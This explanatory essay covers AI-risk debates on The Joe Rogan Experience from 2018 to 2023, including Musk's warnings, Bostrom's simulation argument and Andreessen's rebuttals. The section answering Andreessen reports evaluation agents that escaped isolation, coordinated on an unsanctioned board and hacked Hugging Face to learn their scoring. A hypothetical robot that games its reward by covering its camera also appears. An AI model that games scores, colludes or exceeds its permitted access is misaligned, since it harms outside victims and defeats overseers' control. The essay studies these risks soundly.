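# AI risk on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2018 to 2023

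## The podcast, its audience and the terms of the AI debate

*The Joe Rogan Experience* is an American talk podcast hosted by the comedian Joe Rogan since December 2009. Comedians, fighters, scientists and politicians come to the studio and talk with Rogan for hours. Between 2018 and 2023, several guests discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) might seriously harm people. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned about the danger in September 2018, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in September 2019. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, dismissed the warnings in July 2023. By then the show was the most popular podcast in the United States, so the arguments had a far larger potential audience than the books and papers they came from. There is little evidence on whether they changed listeners' beliefs.

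### How the show works

Rogan started in stand-up comedy in 1988, later hosted television programmes, and still works as a commentator for the UFC, a mixed martial arts promotion. He learned to interview on the air. The podcast began with Rogan and a friend, Brian Redban, in front of their laptops, and much of the first broadcast was silence while they worked out the equipment. By early 2024 Rogan had released more than 2,200 episodes. Episodes normally last two to three hours, and at least one ran past five.

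In *The Art of Podcasting with Joe Rogan*, an interview Spotify published when it renewed his contract in 2024, Rogan said he "definitely sucked at it" in the early days, when he did not know when to stop talking and listen. He still uses no script. He invites people he is curious about and says he never books anyone just for being popular.

Rogan usually interviews one guest, or two who have come together, whereas a radio producer planning a programme on the dangers of AI would probably look for two who disagree. Any objection to what a guest says therefore has to come from Rogan or wait for another episode, which can take years. Andreessen, for example, appeared nearly four years after Bostrom.

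Rogan's producer, Jamie Vernon, looks things up during the conversation. Silicon Valley Watcher, in an admiring description of the show, credits the two of them with stopping false claims on the spot, but they do not do so consistently. CNN counted 32 false claims by Donald Trump in a single interview during the 2024 campaign and found that Rogan had rebutted none of them. Much of the show's talk about AI consisted of forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet, and a web search does less to check these than to settle a date or find a video of a robot.

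Long episodes help a guest with a complicated case, because three hours is enough for an argument with four or five steps, which would not fit into a television slot of a few minutes. The drawback is that AI is often only one of many subjects in an episode. Musk and Rogan discussed flamethrowers and Los Angeles traffic before they got to AI.

### How many people listen

Full episodes went up on YouTube from 2013. In May 2020 Rogan announced a licensing deal with Spotify, reportedly worth more than $200 million, and from December 2020 complete new episodes were available only on Spotify, with clips on YouTube. The exclusivity ended in February 2024. Jones (2024), in *Exclusive podcasts have lost their allure for Spotify chief Daniel Ek*, attributes the change mainly to advertising, because the price of the ads Spotify sells in podcasts depends partly on audience size, and keeping a show inside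 one app limits its audience.

Musk and Bostrom appeared while YouTube still showed a public view count under each full episode. The guests of 2023 appeared while the show was exclusive to Spotify, which, as RAIN News' *Edison Research Top 50 U.S. podcasts* notes, kept its numbers private. There is therefore no common measure for comparing the audience that heard the warnings with the audience that heard Andreessen reject them.

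The available audience figures count different things. Rogan said in April 2019 that the show had 190 million downloads a month. A download is a copy of one episode, so someone who downloaded ten episodes that month counts ten times, and some downloads are never played. A YouTube view counts one play, so one person can account for several views, and a viewer may have left long before the conversation reached AI. Views also vary enormously between episodes, so an average for the show would be a poor guide to how many people watched Bostrom. The most watched episode, from June 2019, has more than 66 million views. Its guest was Bob Lazar, a conspiracy theorist known for his stories about extraterrestrials.

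Edison Research, a polling firm, surveys podcast listeners every quarter. Rogan's show came first in its ranking *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q3 2023*, as it had the quarter before. The firm questioned 5,409 people aged 13 and over who listen to podcasts every week, between 10 July and 29 September 2023, starting in the month of Andreessen's appearance. According to Edison Research's *Controversy, Collaborations Catapult Newcomers in Q3 2023 Top 50 U.S. Podcast List* (2023), respondents named the podcasts they had heard in the past week, and the firm ranked shows by the percentage who named them. This method works even for a show whose host platform publishes no audience figures, but the ranking doesn't give the number of listeners, and it covers the show as a whole rather than any particular episode.

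In March 2024, a feature Spotify was testing showed that Rogan had 14.5 million followers, nearly three times as many as the next show. That count includes some people who never listen and omits the many listeners who don't follow the show. Tubefilter's *Joe Rogan has 14.5 million Spotify followers* quotes Spotify's warning that the number "doesn't represent a show's total audience", so the headline of The Daily Beast's *Spotify Reveals the True Size of Joe Rogan’s Audience* considerably overstates what the number shows.

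A podcast's rank can vary widely with the measure used. TED Talks Daily was second by followers, with about five million, but on Spotify's list of top podcasts for 2023 it was only tenth worldwide and missed the American top 25. Rogan was first on every one of these lists, so his rank is about as secure as such rankings get, but the size of his audience is uncertain. Adding his 14.5 million followers to the more than 16 million YouTube subscribers that SSRS's *Spotify inks new multiyear deal with podcast host Joe Rogan* gives for early 2024 would not settle it, since many people will be in both groups.

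The best survey of the general public came later, in Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*. From 10 to 16 March 2025, Pew asked 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. Of those surveyed, 57% had heard of *The Joe Rogan Experience* and 12% said they regularly got news there. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 22% regularly got news from the show, the same share as for CBS News, compared with 2% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Pew also found that 31% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats trusted the show as a news source.

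These numbers can't be assumed to hold for 2018. The survey was conducted more than a year after the last AI episode considered here, and after the 2024 election, in which Rogan interviewed Trump and then endorsed him. In 2020 Rogan had said he would probably vote for Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and his audience's politics may have shifted along with his own. Pew ran a similar survey in 2019 but worded the question differently, so the two surveys can't be used to measure a trend. The question is also only about getting news from the show. Somebody who listens every week for the comedians could truthfully say that they do not get news from it, and might still have listened to the three-hour interview with Bostrom.

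### What the guests were arguing about

"AI risk" is the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as an army using it against an enemy or a criminal using it to break into a bank. The system does what its user wants. Loss of control is when the system pursues something that nobody wanted and people can't stop or correct it.

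The two dangers call for different remedies. Against misuse, a government can restrict who gets the technology, punish those who abuse it and build defences. None of that helps much if the danger comes from the machine itself. In that case the builders have to make it safe before anyone switches it on, or not build it at all. A person can consistently take one danger seriously and think the other is science fiction. Rogan's guests divide along this line, and two people who both say they are worried about AI may be worried about different things.

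An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but can never recover, for example under a tyranny that no one can overthrow. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or a war fought with autonomous weapons would cause severe harm but need not be existential.

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that can beat every human alive is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

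Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is harder than it sounds because developers have to turn what they want into something a computer can score, and a high score may not mean they got what they wanted. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt, for example, could earn them by covering the camera. That failure would do little harm, but the fear is that a similar one could occur in a system clever enough to resist correction. Alignment in this sense addresses loss of control but does not protect against misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to kill people.

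The singularity, finally, is a point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. In the usual account, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to design a better version of itself, that version designs a better one still, and each round takes less time than the last. The term leaves open whether the result is good or bad for people, and some who expect a singularity look forward to it.

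### How Rogan came to the subject

Rogan was already afraid of AI when he interviewed Musk in 2018. "You scare the shit out of me when you talk about AI," he told Musk, according to the transcript on The Singju Post. He said Sam Harris, an author and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, scared him too. Rogan said he had not considered the matter until he "had a podcast with Sam once", and that he then began to think of AI as a genie that would never go back into the bottle.

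He did not say which podcast. It was most likely an episode from early June 2016. *Marathon Man* (Spingies, 2016), a blog post of 7 June, gives an hour-by-hour guide to the four-and-a-half-hour conversation. AI "and its implications for humanity" came up in the fourth hour, along with boxing, zoos, population growth and inequality. This is the earliest of Harris's visits that can be shown to have covered AI. The identification is not certain, because Harris had been on the show before and returned on 4 April 2017, in an episode that TheTVDB's *Joe Rogan Experience #940* (2019) lists at 150 minutes.

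Harris's views at the time are better documented. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) argues from only two premises that people will probably build machines of superhuman intelligence one day. The first is that computers will keep improving unless some disaster stops us. The second is that matter can produce general intelligence, the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar settings, because the human brain is matter and produces it. Harris sees no reason why a suitably advanced computer could not do the same.

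This argument that such machines are possible is hard to fault, at least for anyone who thinks the mind is physical. However, it gives no date and does not by itself show that the machines would be dangerous. Harris argued that they could be in his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has had more than five million views. He worries that we may create something that treats us the way we treat ants, whose nests we build over without malice.

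Some listeners to the 2016 episode were unconvinced. In the comments under the post by Spingies, one reader objected that the AI people feared would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Another answered that an AI improves by rewriting its own code, which breaks no more physical laws than a beginner does by becoming a good pianist. The second argument is stronger, but it goes too far in treating physical limits as almost irrelevant. Code runs on chips, and their need for electricity could slow a singularity without ruling one out. The readers also disagreed about Rogan. One complained that he "generally buys into whatever his guests happen to be peddling". Another thought he compared well with the hosts Bill Maher and Dave Rubin, and said that he pushed back against his guests and often admitted he might be wrong. A few comments on one blog are not a representative sample of Rogan's audience,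 but the complaint that he is too easily persuaded is relevant when he agrees with Musk.

In February 2018, Harris returned to the subject on his own podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the alignment problem. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018) is a complete transcript of the episode. Harris had passed a similar fear to Rogan. The images of the machine that treats people like ants and the genie that nobody can put back both describe a loss of control. Rogan already had this fear in mind when Musk came on his show that September, and Musk raised the other danger, that people would use AI against each other first.

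## Elon Musk in 2018 and Nick Bostrom in 2019

Musk's episode, number 1169, streamed live on the night of 6 to 7 September 2018. AI came up through a joke. Rogan asked how he could run a car company, a rocket company and a tunnelling company at once, and Musk said he was an alien. Rogan said he had wondered about that, or whether Musk might be a superior AI that had come to fix things for a while. Musk replied that he was not bad for a human, but that humans would not come close to matching AI.

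### Musk's warning

Rogan asked Musk whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said it was, though less than it used to be, because he had become fatalistic. He was certain that AI would end up outside human control but did not know whether that would be bad. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In the nearer term, he expected people to find AI very tempting as a weapon, and he thought the most likely danger was humans using it against each other.

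Musk said little about why people would lose control. When Rogan asked how far away a machine with a mind of its own was, Musk gave no date. He instead described Google and the social networks as "cybernetic collectives" of people and machines, in which every user's questions help to program the AI. He called humanity the "biological bootloader" for AI, after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. As people build better machines, he said, the human share of all intelligence shrinks until it is very small.

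A small human share of total intelligence does not by itself mean that humans have no control. Rogan supplied the usual missing step when he said that AI would be able to improve itself and do thousands of years of innovation very quickly. Musk agreed, and compared the singularity to a black hole, where nobody can see past the event horizon. But if nobody can predict what happens after the singularity, it is odd to be sure that humans will not be in charge.

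Rogan then imagined an AI looking at human wars, pollution and politics and deciding that the species was not worth keeping. Musk asked how much people think about chimpanzees, meaning that they hardly do. Rogan said he talked about chimps in every episode, but Musk's point is still a good one, and close to the one Harris makes about ants.

### Regulation that comes too late

Musk's most developed argument was that government regulates too slowly to deal with AI. Normally, he said, a new technology causes damage or death, people protest, and rules follow after years of investigation. By his account, the car industry fought off a seat belt requirement for more than a decade, even though the figures plainly showed that belts saved lives. He said ten years would be too long to wait once AI became dangerous.

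The seat belt comparison works only if harm from AI is both fast and irreversible. Many people died because seat belt laws came late, but each crash killed only a few, and everyone else could still change the rules. Learning from accidents is reasonable when the accidents are small enough to survive. Later in the episode, Musk described Tesla doing this. Drivers were falling asleep in moving Teslas, so the company changed its software to slow the car, switch on the emergency lights and wake them.

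Musk asserted that AI is different but did not show that it is. If he is right that a machine could rapidly improve itself and then escape control, there may be no second attempt, and his conclusion follows. It follows less clearly for the danger he called most likely, which is people using AI as a weapon. That might go on for years while governments watched, argued and negotiated limits, as they have with other weapons. Some misuse could also do sudden and permanent harm, but that needs a separate argument.

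Musk said he had spent years trying to get people to slow AI down. He had met Barack Obama, who listened, and had spoken to Congress and to a meeting of all 50 state governors. He said none of it had any effect, either because people did not understand or because they thought the problem was far off, and that this had made him a fatalist.

Musk's request had been modest in that he wanted a government committee to find out what AI developers were doing before it proposed any rules. This answers a fair objection to early regulation, that officials who don't understand a technology will regulate it badly. It doesn't fully solve the problem of delay, because the committee would still have to finish learning and get its rules adopted before the danger arrived. The request is also in tension with his certainty that humans will lose control. If a committee could have helped, the outcome was not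 fixed, so his fatalism is best read as a forecast about what governments would do.

Rogan did not want the government involved. "I want you to handle this," he told Musk, and said he would not listen to Mike Pence, then vice president, on the subject. Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies. Rogan suggested that companies could perhaps agree among themselves, as with agreements not to dump toxic waste in the ocean. That example rather supports Musk, because dumping at sea is profitable and governments made treaties and laws against it for that reason. A company that kept a private promise on AI would risk falling behind one that did not. As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would each create a federal AI regulator, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, and the government's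 early access to top models rests on an officially voluntary framework.

### Joining the machines

Musk thought that if people cannot control AI, the best outcome was to merge with it. He described the brain as having two layers that work well together, the limbic system, or primitive brain, and the cortex, which does the thinking. AI would be a third layer. He said a phone already makes its owner a kind of cyborg, since it stores everything and can answer almost any question, but people communicate with it through their thumbs, which he compared to a "tiny straw". Neuralink, which he had co-founded in 2016, was working on a high-bandwidth connection between brain and computer. In his view, enough bandwidth would keep AI from becoming separate from people. Anybody who wanted superhuman cognition could have it, and if billions of people did, the future would be the sum of what they all wanted.

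Musk's best point was that the cortex, the cleverer layer of the brain, spends most of its effort keeping the primitive layer happy. If that is true, a more intelligent layer does not automatically take control, and a third layer might serve the other two in the same way.

The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, whereas an AI layer would be a product that a company had trained separately, with its own objectives, and it could keep running without the person. A faster connection would carry more information in both directions but wouldn't determine whether the person or the AI was in control. If the AI's objectives conflicted with the user's, a high-bandwidth connection to the user's brain might well make things worse. The merge therefore requires solving alignment beforehand or along the way, but Musk talked about it as a problem of data rates.

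It is also a poor answer to misuse. Even if many people had superhuman abilities, they would still have enemies. Later in the episode Rogan wondered whether such people would stop caring about money and status, and Musk said that competition would only move to a different arena: "Darwin's not going away." The sum of billions of human wills would include the wills of people who want to hurt one another. Competition might also favour any group that dropped the slow biological part and let the machine work alone. Rogan didn't raise these objections. He asked what the enhanced people would be like, and Musk also said that a person who died might be able to upload into a new unit.

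Musk had a commercial interest in this remedy. He told a very large audience that humanity's best hope was the kind of product his own company was developing, and he promised an interesting announcement within months. He was open about that connection, but he did not mention OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had co-founded in 2015 and whose board he had left in February 2018. Listeners who heard that he had spent years asking people to slow down would have wanted to know about his role in starting it, even though its founders had presented it as a way to make AI safe and it did not simply contradict his warnings.

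### What the newspapers noticed

The episode became famous for Musk smoking marijuana rather than for its discussion of AI. Late in the conversation Rogan lit a joint of tobacco and marijuana, and Musk took a puff after checking that it was legal. Before the show ended, friends were messaging him to ask what he was doing. According to the Singju Post's introduction to the transcript, the moment made headlines around the world and briefly hurt Tesla's share price. The shares fell about 6% that day, but Tesla also disclosed that its chief accounting officer was leaving after a month in the job, which may have contributed to the fall.

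Some reporters wrote about Musk's ideas, but not necessarily about his warning on AI. Space.com's story of 7 September, *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*, was about his view that our reality is probably somebody's computer program. Someone who followed the episode only through the press could easily have missed his call for government oversight of AI.

The Singju Post writes in its introduction to the episode that Musk fears AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he makes no such comparison in the transcript. He had made it in an August 2014 tweet recommending a book by Nick Bostrom.

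### Bostrom and the second half of episode 1350

Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, had already made a much fuller case for worry than Musk did on the show. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and acquiring resources would usually help the machine achieve it. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might therefore use up things that people need to live and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom thus gave a reason, which Musk did not, why an AI outside human control would tend to be dangerous rather than merely unpredictable. Critics can still question whether developers would build such a single-minded system.

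Much of Bostrom's conversation with Rogan was about another of his ideas, the simulation argument. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) dates the episode to 12 September 2019 and says the discussion of simulations starts about an hour and 17 minutes in. He writes that a single objection from Rogan became the focus of the second half.

Rogan had tried the same objection on Musk a year earlier. In Musk's version of the argument, video games keep improving, and at any rate of improvement they will one day be indistinguishable from reality unless civilisation ends first, so we are most likely in a simulation already. Rogan answered that such simulations may be inevitable one day, but "we're not there yet". Musk conceded that we could be in base reality, the one that nobody is simulating. When Rogan raised the point again a little later, Musk questioned what it means to be in a place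 at all. He never explained why future simulations would make it likely that we are in one now.

Bostrom's argument includes that missing step and reaches a more cautious conclusion. He concludes only that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that can run them hardly ever do, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

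The arithmetic comes from his original paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the necessary technology, q the share of those that choose to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number each of them runs. To keep it simple, suppose that every simulated history contains as many people as a real one. For each real history there are then p × q × N simulated ones, and the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

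p × q × N / (p × q × N + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred gets that far, one in ten of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs 10,000 simulations. Then p × q × N is 10, and 10 in every 11 people, or about 91%, are simulated. If each runs ten million simulations instead, the share is 99.99%. Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation could run a great many simulations with a small part of its resources. If N is that large, the simulated share can be low only if p or q is extremely close to zero, and those are the first two possibilities on his list.

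In 2020, Bostrom explained to another podcaster, the computer scientist Lex Fridman, how to get from the share of people who are simulated to the chance that you are. Fridman had noticed that the conversation with Rogan "got stuck a little bit" at this step. In *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation*, a clip from the Fridman interview, Bostrom states a rule he calls the bland principle of indifference. Under this rule, if you can't tell from your experience which of two groups you belong to, the probability you assign to each should be proportional to its size. If there are ten times as many simulated people as unsimulated ones, the odds that you are simulated are ten to one.

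He supports the rule with a series of cases. If everybody with your experiences were simulated, you could be certain you were too. If 99.9% of them were, it would be strange to drop to an even chance because of a few exceptions. Your confidence should rise smoothly towards certainty as the simulated share approaches 100%.

### Rogan's fourth option

Rogan held that we might simply be early, living in the original history before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom calls this Rogan's "notorious 'fourth option'" and replies that we could be early, but that we have to ask how probable that is. Suppose ten of eleven people are simulated and none of the eleven can tell whether they are. Ten will be wrong if they all guess that they are early and real, but only one will be wrong if they all guess that they are simulated.

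This is a good reply on Bostrom's terms, and it shows that the fourth option is not a separate one. The calculation already allows a one-in-eleven chance that we are early and real. If nobody ever runs the simulations, either the first or the second possibility on his list is true. Rogan's remark to Musk that things feel real when you touch them doesn't help either, because a simulated person would say the same. Bostrom also points out that our brains produce dreams full of absurdities that we usually don't notice until we wake.

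Yet Rogan was questioning the weakest part of the argument. The rule applies only to people who can't tell which group they are in, and people know a good deal about their situation. If every simulation our descendants ran were set in ancient Rome, nobody listening to a podcast in 2019 would have reason to think they were inside one. Bostrom can say that some simulations would be set in our period, but the people in them would still have lives that differ from ours in many details. He has to treat those differences as irrelevant, and the phrase "experiences like ours" is too vague to establish which ones are.

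This way of reasoning may also lead to implausible conclusions. Bostrom told Fridman about the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If you think there is a 5% chance that humanity will end at 200 billion people and a 95% chance that it will reach 200 trillion, a birth rank as low as ours is a thousand times more likely with the smaller total. Accepting the random draw then raises the chance of early extinction from 5% to about 98%. Few people believe that they can learn so much about the future from their date of birth. Bostrom regards the doomsday argument as inconclusive and says that his simulation argument needs a much weaker assumption, because we know our approximate place in the order of births but don't know whether we are simulated. This difference matters if we are as ignorant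 about whether we are simulated as he supposes.

On the page for the full interview, Lex Fridman Podcast *#83*, the explanation of the Rogan conversation takes a little over four minutes. Rogan had argued with Bostrom for far longer, which can seem frustrating or admirable. His persistence counts against the complaint that he accepts whatever his guests tell him. But he was mostly wrong in that argument, which was about probability, and he had earlier barely challenged Musk's claim that humans will lose control of AI.

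Musk and Bostrom also differ in how sure they are that we live in a simulation. Musk told Rogan that we most likely do, while Bostrom gives it a "substantial probability" and declines to name a figure. Bostrom says that many people who accept his argument find it obvious which of the three possibilities is true, but they disagree about which one it is.

The simulation argument has some bearing on AI risk. The first of its three possibilities is extinction before technological maturity, and evidence that advanced AI destroys nearly every civilisation that builds it would make that possibility more likely and the other two less likely. Bostrom also thinks the argument may affect how people should go about creating superintelligence. He finds no radical implications for everyday life, however, and recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind. The second half of the episode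 gave listeners little guidance on what to do about AI.

### Other guests, 2018 to 2021

Rogan heard other views of AI in these years. Ben Goertzel, who came on in December 2018, was much more hopeful than Musk. He is a researcher who wants to build machines with general intelligence and keep any one company or government from controlling them. In February 2019 Andrew Yang, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, warned that automation would destroy millions of jobs and proposed to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Machines can put people out of work while doing exactly what their owners want, so Yang's concern was different from the misuse and loss of control that worried Musk. Musk returned in May 2020, when he again promoted Neuralink's brain implant, and in February 2021.

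## Marc Andreessen and the other AI guests of 2023

By mid-2023, millions of people were using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released the previous November. US policymakers were debating how to regulate such systems, and in July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #22* called the commitments "a foundation for the future".

Two days before that announcement, on 19 July, Rogan released episode *#2010* (2023), a conversation of two and three-quarter hours with Marc Andreessen. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. The firm invests in AI and had led a $150 million funding round for Character.AI, a chatbot company, in March 2023, so strict rules on AI could have cost him money.

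Six weeks before the episode, Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on a16z's website. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Reports of the Rogan episode quote him on China and open-source software. In the essay, he argues that machines will not turn on people, that safety rules lead to censorship, and that big companies want those rules for profit.

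### Software that wants nothing

Andreessen had discussed AI sentience with Rogan a year earlier, in July 2022. A Google engineer had lost his job after making public his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, and saying it had come to life. Andreessen told Rogan that the program was only "playing back what people say", according to Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan in awe while discussing reports of Google creating sentient AI*. Rogan replied that people also learn to talk by copying those around them, and said that LaMDA was at least in a "weird fog of what makes a person a person".

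Andreessen answered by citing the Turing test, which a computer passes if it can convince a person that it is human. People are easy to trick, he said, and sex chatbots had been fooling them for years. A program built to seem real would pass without any awareness, desire or fear.

This is a good reason not to infer consciousness from fluent conversation, though it does not prove that LaMDA had none. "Playing back" is also a poor description of what later models can do. In 2026 Andreessen told Rogan that AI surpasses human experts in fields like medicine and law, according to Shortform's summary of Rogan's *#2501*. His chatbot example is also awkward for what he wrote the year after he gave it, because by his own account the chatbot has no desires, yet it deceives people since someone optimised it to.

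In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that evolution prepared animals, including humans, to fight for survival and that AI has no such history. He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control, and therefore called the idea that it might develop a mind of its own and try to kill us "a superstitious handwave". He wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

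Andreessen is right that AI did not evolve as animals did, but a system can have a goal in the sense that matters here without feeling anything. A chess program doesn't wish to win, yet it finds the moves that beat you and blocks the ones that would save you. A more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way, and Bostrom argues that it would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, singles out Andreessen's sentence about AI not being alive for its "questionable assumptions" and complains that he otherwise psychoanalyses the people who worry.

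His other premise, that people control AI, is something he needed to show. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, replied on the website of his *Dwarkesh Podcast* a week after the essay. He called the claim that you will completely control any system you build "obviously false", and said that a hacker like Andreessen should know it. Ordinary software already surprises the people who write it, and large AI models are harder to control because their developers train them on examples and scores instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

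The evidence on this point is now much better than what either man had in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

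These agents were pursuing a score, and breaking into another company's computers looked useful for that. This explanation doesn't require them to have been alive or to have hated anyone. They behaved like the cleaning robot that covers its own camera, but on a larger scale and with an outside victim. Andreessen could fairly reply that the agents killed nobody and that engineers can fix bad containment. The incident shows that people can fail to control an AI system they built and own, though it doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

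It also partly answers the essay's complaint that the people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. The claim that AI will end humanity is hard to test in advance, but it is not hard to test whether agents trained to get high scores will sometimes break out of their restrictions to get them. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of this behavior.

### What people would lose by waiting

Andreessen's positive case starts with the claim that human intelligence has given us medicine, law, science and art, and that AI can add to it in all of these fields. The essay predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor, and that every scientist and doctor will have an AI partner. If the benefits are that large, delaying AI means that more people die and children get a worse education.

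Slowing AI down would delay real benefits, and people who want to do it should count that loss. Whether the loss outweighs the danger depends on how big the danger is. Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year. A two-year delay would then mean two million more deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would on average save eight million of the eight billion people now alive, before counting anyone born later. These numbers are made up, and a delay might not reduce the risk at all. But someone who accepts everything Andreessen says about tutors and doctors could still favour waiting. To rule that out, Andreessen needs the toaster argument, which is his basis for putting the risk at roughly zero.

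### Censors and bootleggers

Andreessen makes a slippery slope argument about censorship. Almost everybody agrees that a few kinds of content should be illegal. Once a company has a system for blocking those, he argues, governments and campaigners press it to block more, as he thinks they did with social media. AI will come between people and much of what they read and do, so whoever decides what it may say will have enormous power. The headline of Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, comes from this part of the essay.

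A person can share this fear and also think AI is dangerous. "Safety" covers two activities. One is deciding which opinions or jokes a chatbot may produce, and there the slippery slope is a real worry. The other is checking whether a system can break into computers, or whether its operators can shut it down. A government could require these checks without taking any view on what chatbots may say. Andreessen's best answer would be that an agency set up to run the checks will gradually start regulating speech as well, which is possible but is a reason to write the law narrowly.

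He also thinks the demand for rules comes from an alliance of what he calls Baptists and bootleggers. The names come from the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought drink was evil and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. His Baptists in AI are people who sincerely believe it is dangerous, and his bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.* (Confino, 2023) summarises the charge as bad-faith actors taking over legitimate calls for regulation to influence the rules.

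The economic argument is sound, since a $10 million licence would be a nuisance to Google but would put a six-person company out of business. But the motives of a rule's supporters do not settle whether the rule is good. Seat belts would have saved lives even if a manufacturer had lobbied for them. Andreessen's motives are also open to question, because his firm, a16z, profits when small AI companies can operate without such costs. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, makes the accusation directly, saying that a16z was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and that its founder began praising a new technology after that market collapsed. This accusation does not refute his arguments any more than the bootlegger charge refutes the case for regulation, but it gives listeners a reason to examine those arguments rather than rely on his authority.

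### Rogan's question about open source

Andreessen proposes open-source AI as a remedy for the concentration of power. If anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer, no company or government can control its output for everyone.

Rogan worried that the government would not allow open-source AI. In an exchange quoted in Blaze Media's *Watch Joe Rogan's face as tech legend shares dark plans* (2023), he asked Andreessen whether, if the open-source movement took hold, the government wouldn't "somehow or other try to regulate that as well." Andreessen replied, "Well that's the threat," and said that people in Washington were trying to work out how to regulate or ban it. Enforcement, he said, would require a program on everybody's computer, or an agent built into every chip, to watch for software that the authorities had not approved. He also asked, "Do you send somebody to their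 house to take their computer away?"

Rogan was afraid of machines when he interviewed Musk in 2018. In this episode he asked about officials, whom he had already distrusted with AI in 2018. He may have raised the older fear elsewhere in the episode, but it does not appear in the exchanges that Blaze Media and Fortune reported.

Andreessen's picture of enforcement is fair for a ban on running models whose files are already on the internet, which would require intrusive surveillance. But training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which a government can inspect without looking at anybody's laptop. It can also require tests before a company publishes a model.

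Andreessen passes over a drawback of open source. It protects people against a company that hoards power, but it makes misuse harder to prevent, since a user can strip out a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. In September 2023 Tristan Harris, who would be Rogan's guest that December, told a closed meeting of senators that his organisation had got Meta's downloadable model Llama 2 to give instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, replied that the instructions were already on the internet. That answer is reasonable as long as it stays true, but it gets weaker as models become able to explain steps that a search engine can't and to correct a user's mistakes.

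### China

Of Andreessen's arguments on the broadcast, Fortune reported the one about China most fully. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, Mollman (2023) reports that Andreessen told Rogan he has two conversations with the same officials. In one, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. In the other, which begins when somebody mentions China, the officials say that American AI has to succeed.

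Andreessen said the Chinese leadership sees AI as "a way to achieve population control", and that it uses the technology at home and sells it abroad. Many countries have bought Chinese 5G networks and can add Chinese AI surveillance to them, and he thought plenty of presidents and prime ministers would find the offer compelling. He said the question of what kind of world we will live in 50 years from now was bigger than America's domestic debates.

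Andreessen did believe in one kind of AI risk. He considered it an urgent danger that a government would misuse AI to keep its people from revolting, but he rejected the idea that humans could lose control of AI. The argument for beating China is therefore weak against someone like Bostrom, because winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built.

The Chinese government was prepared to put conditions on its own companies, so the idea that China would race ahead without restraint was also too simple. On 13 July 2023, six days before the episode, Chinese regulators published rules for generative AI that require some services to pass a security assessment. The rules also require output to uphold "core socialist values", which supports what Andreessen said about political control.

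His two remedies also conflict. If American companies publish their models for anyone to download, Chinese companies and the Chinese police can download them too. That would reduce the lead over China that he wants to protect, even if he could argue that openness is worth it because it makes American technology the world's standard.

### Andreessen's return in 2026

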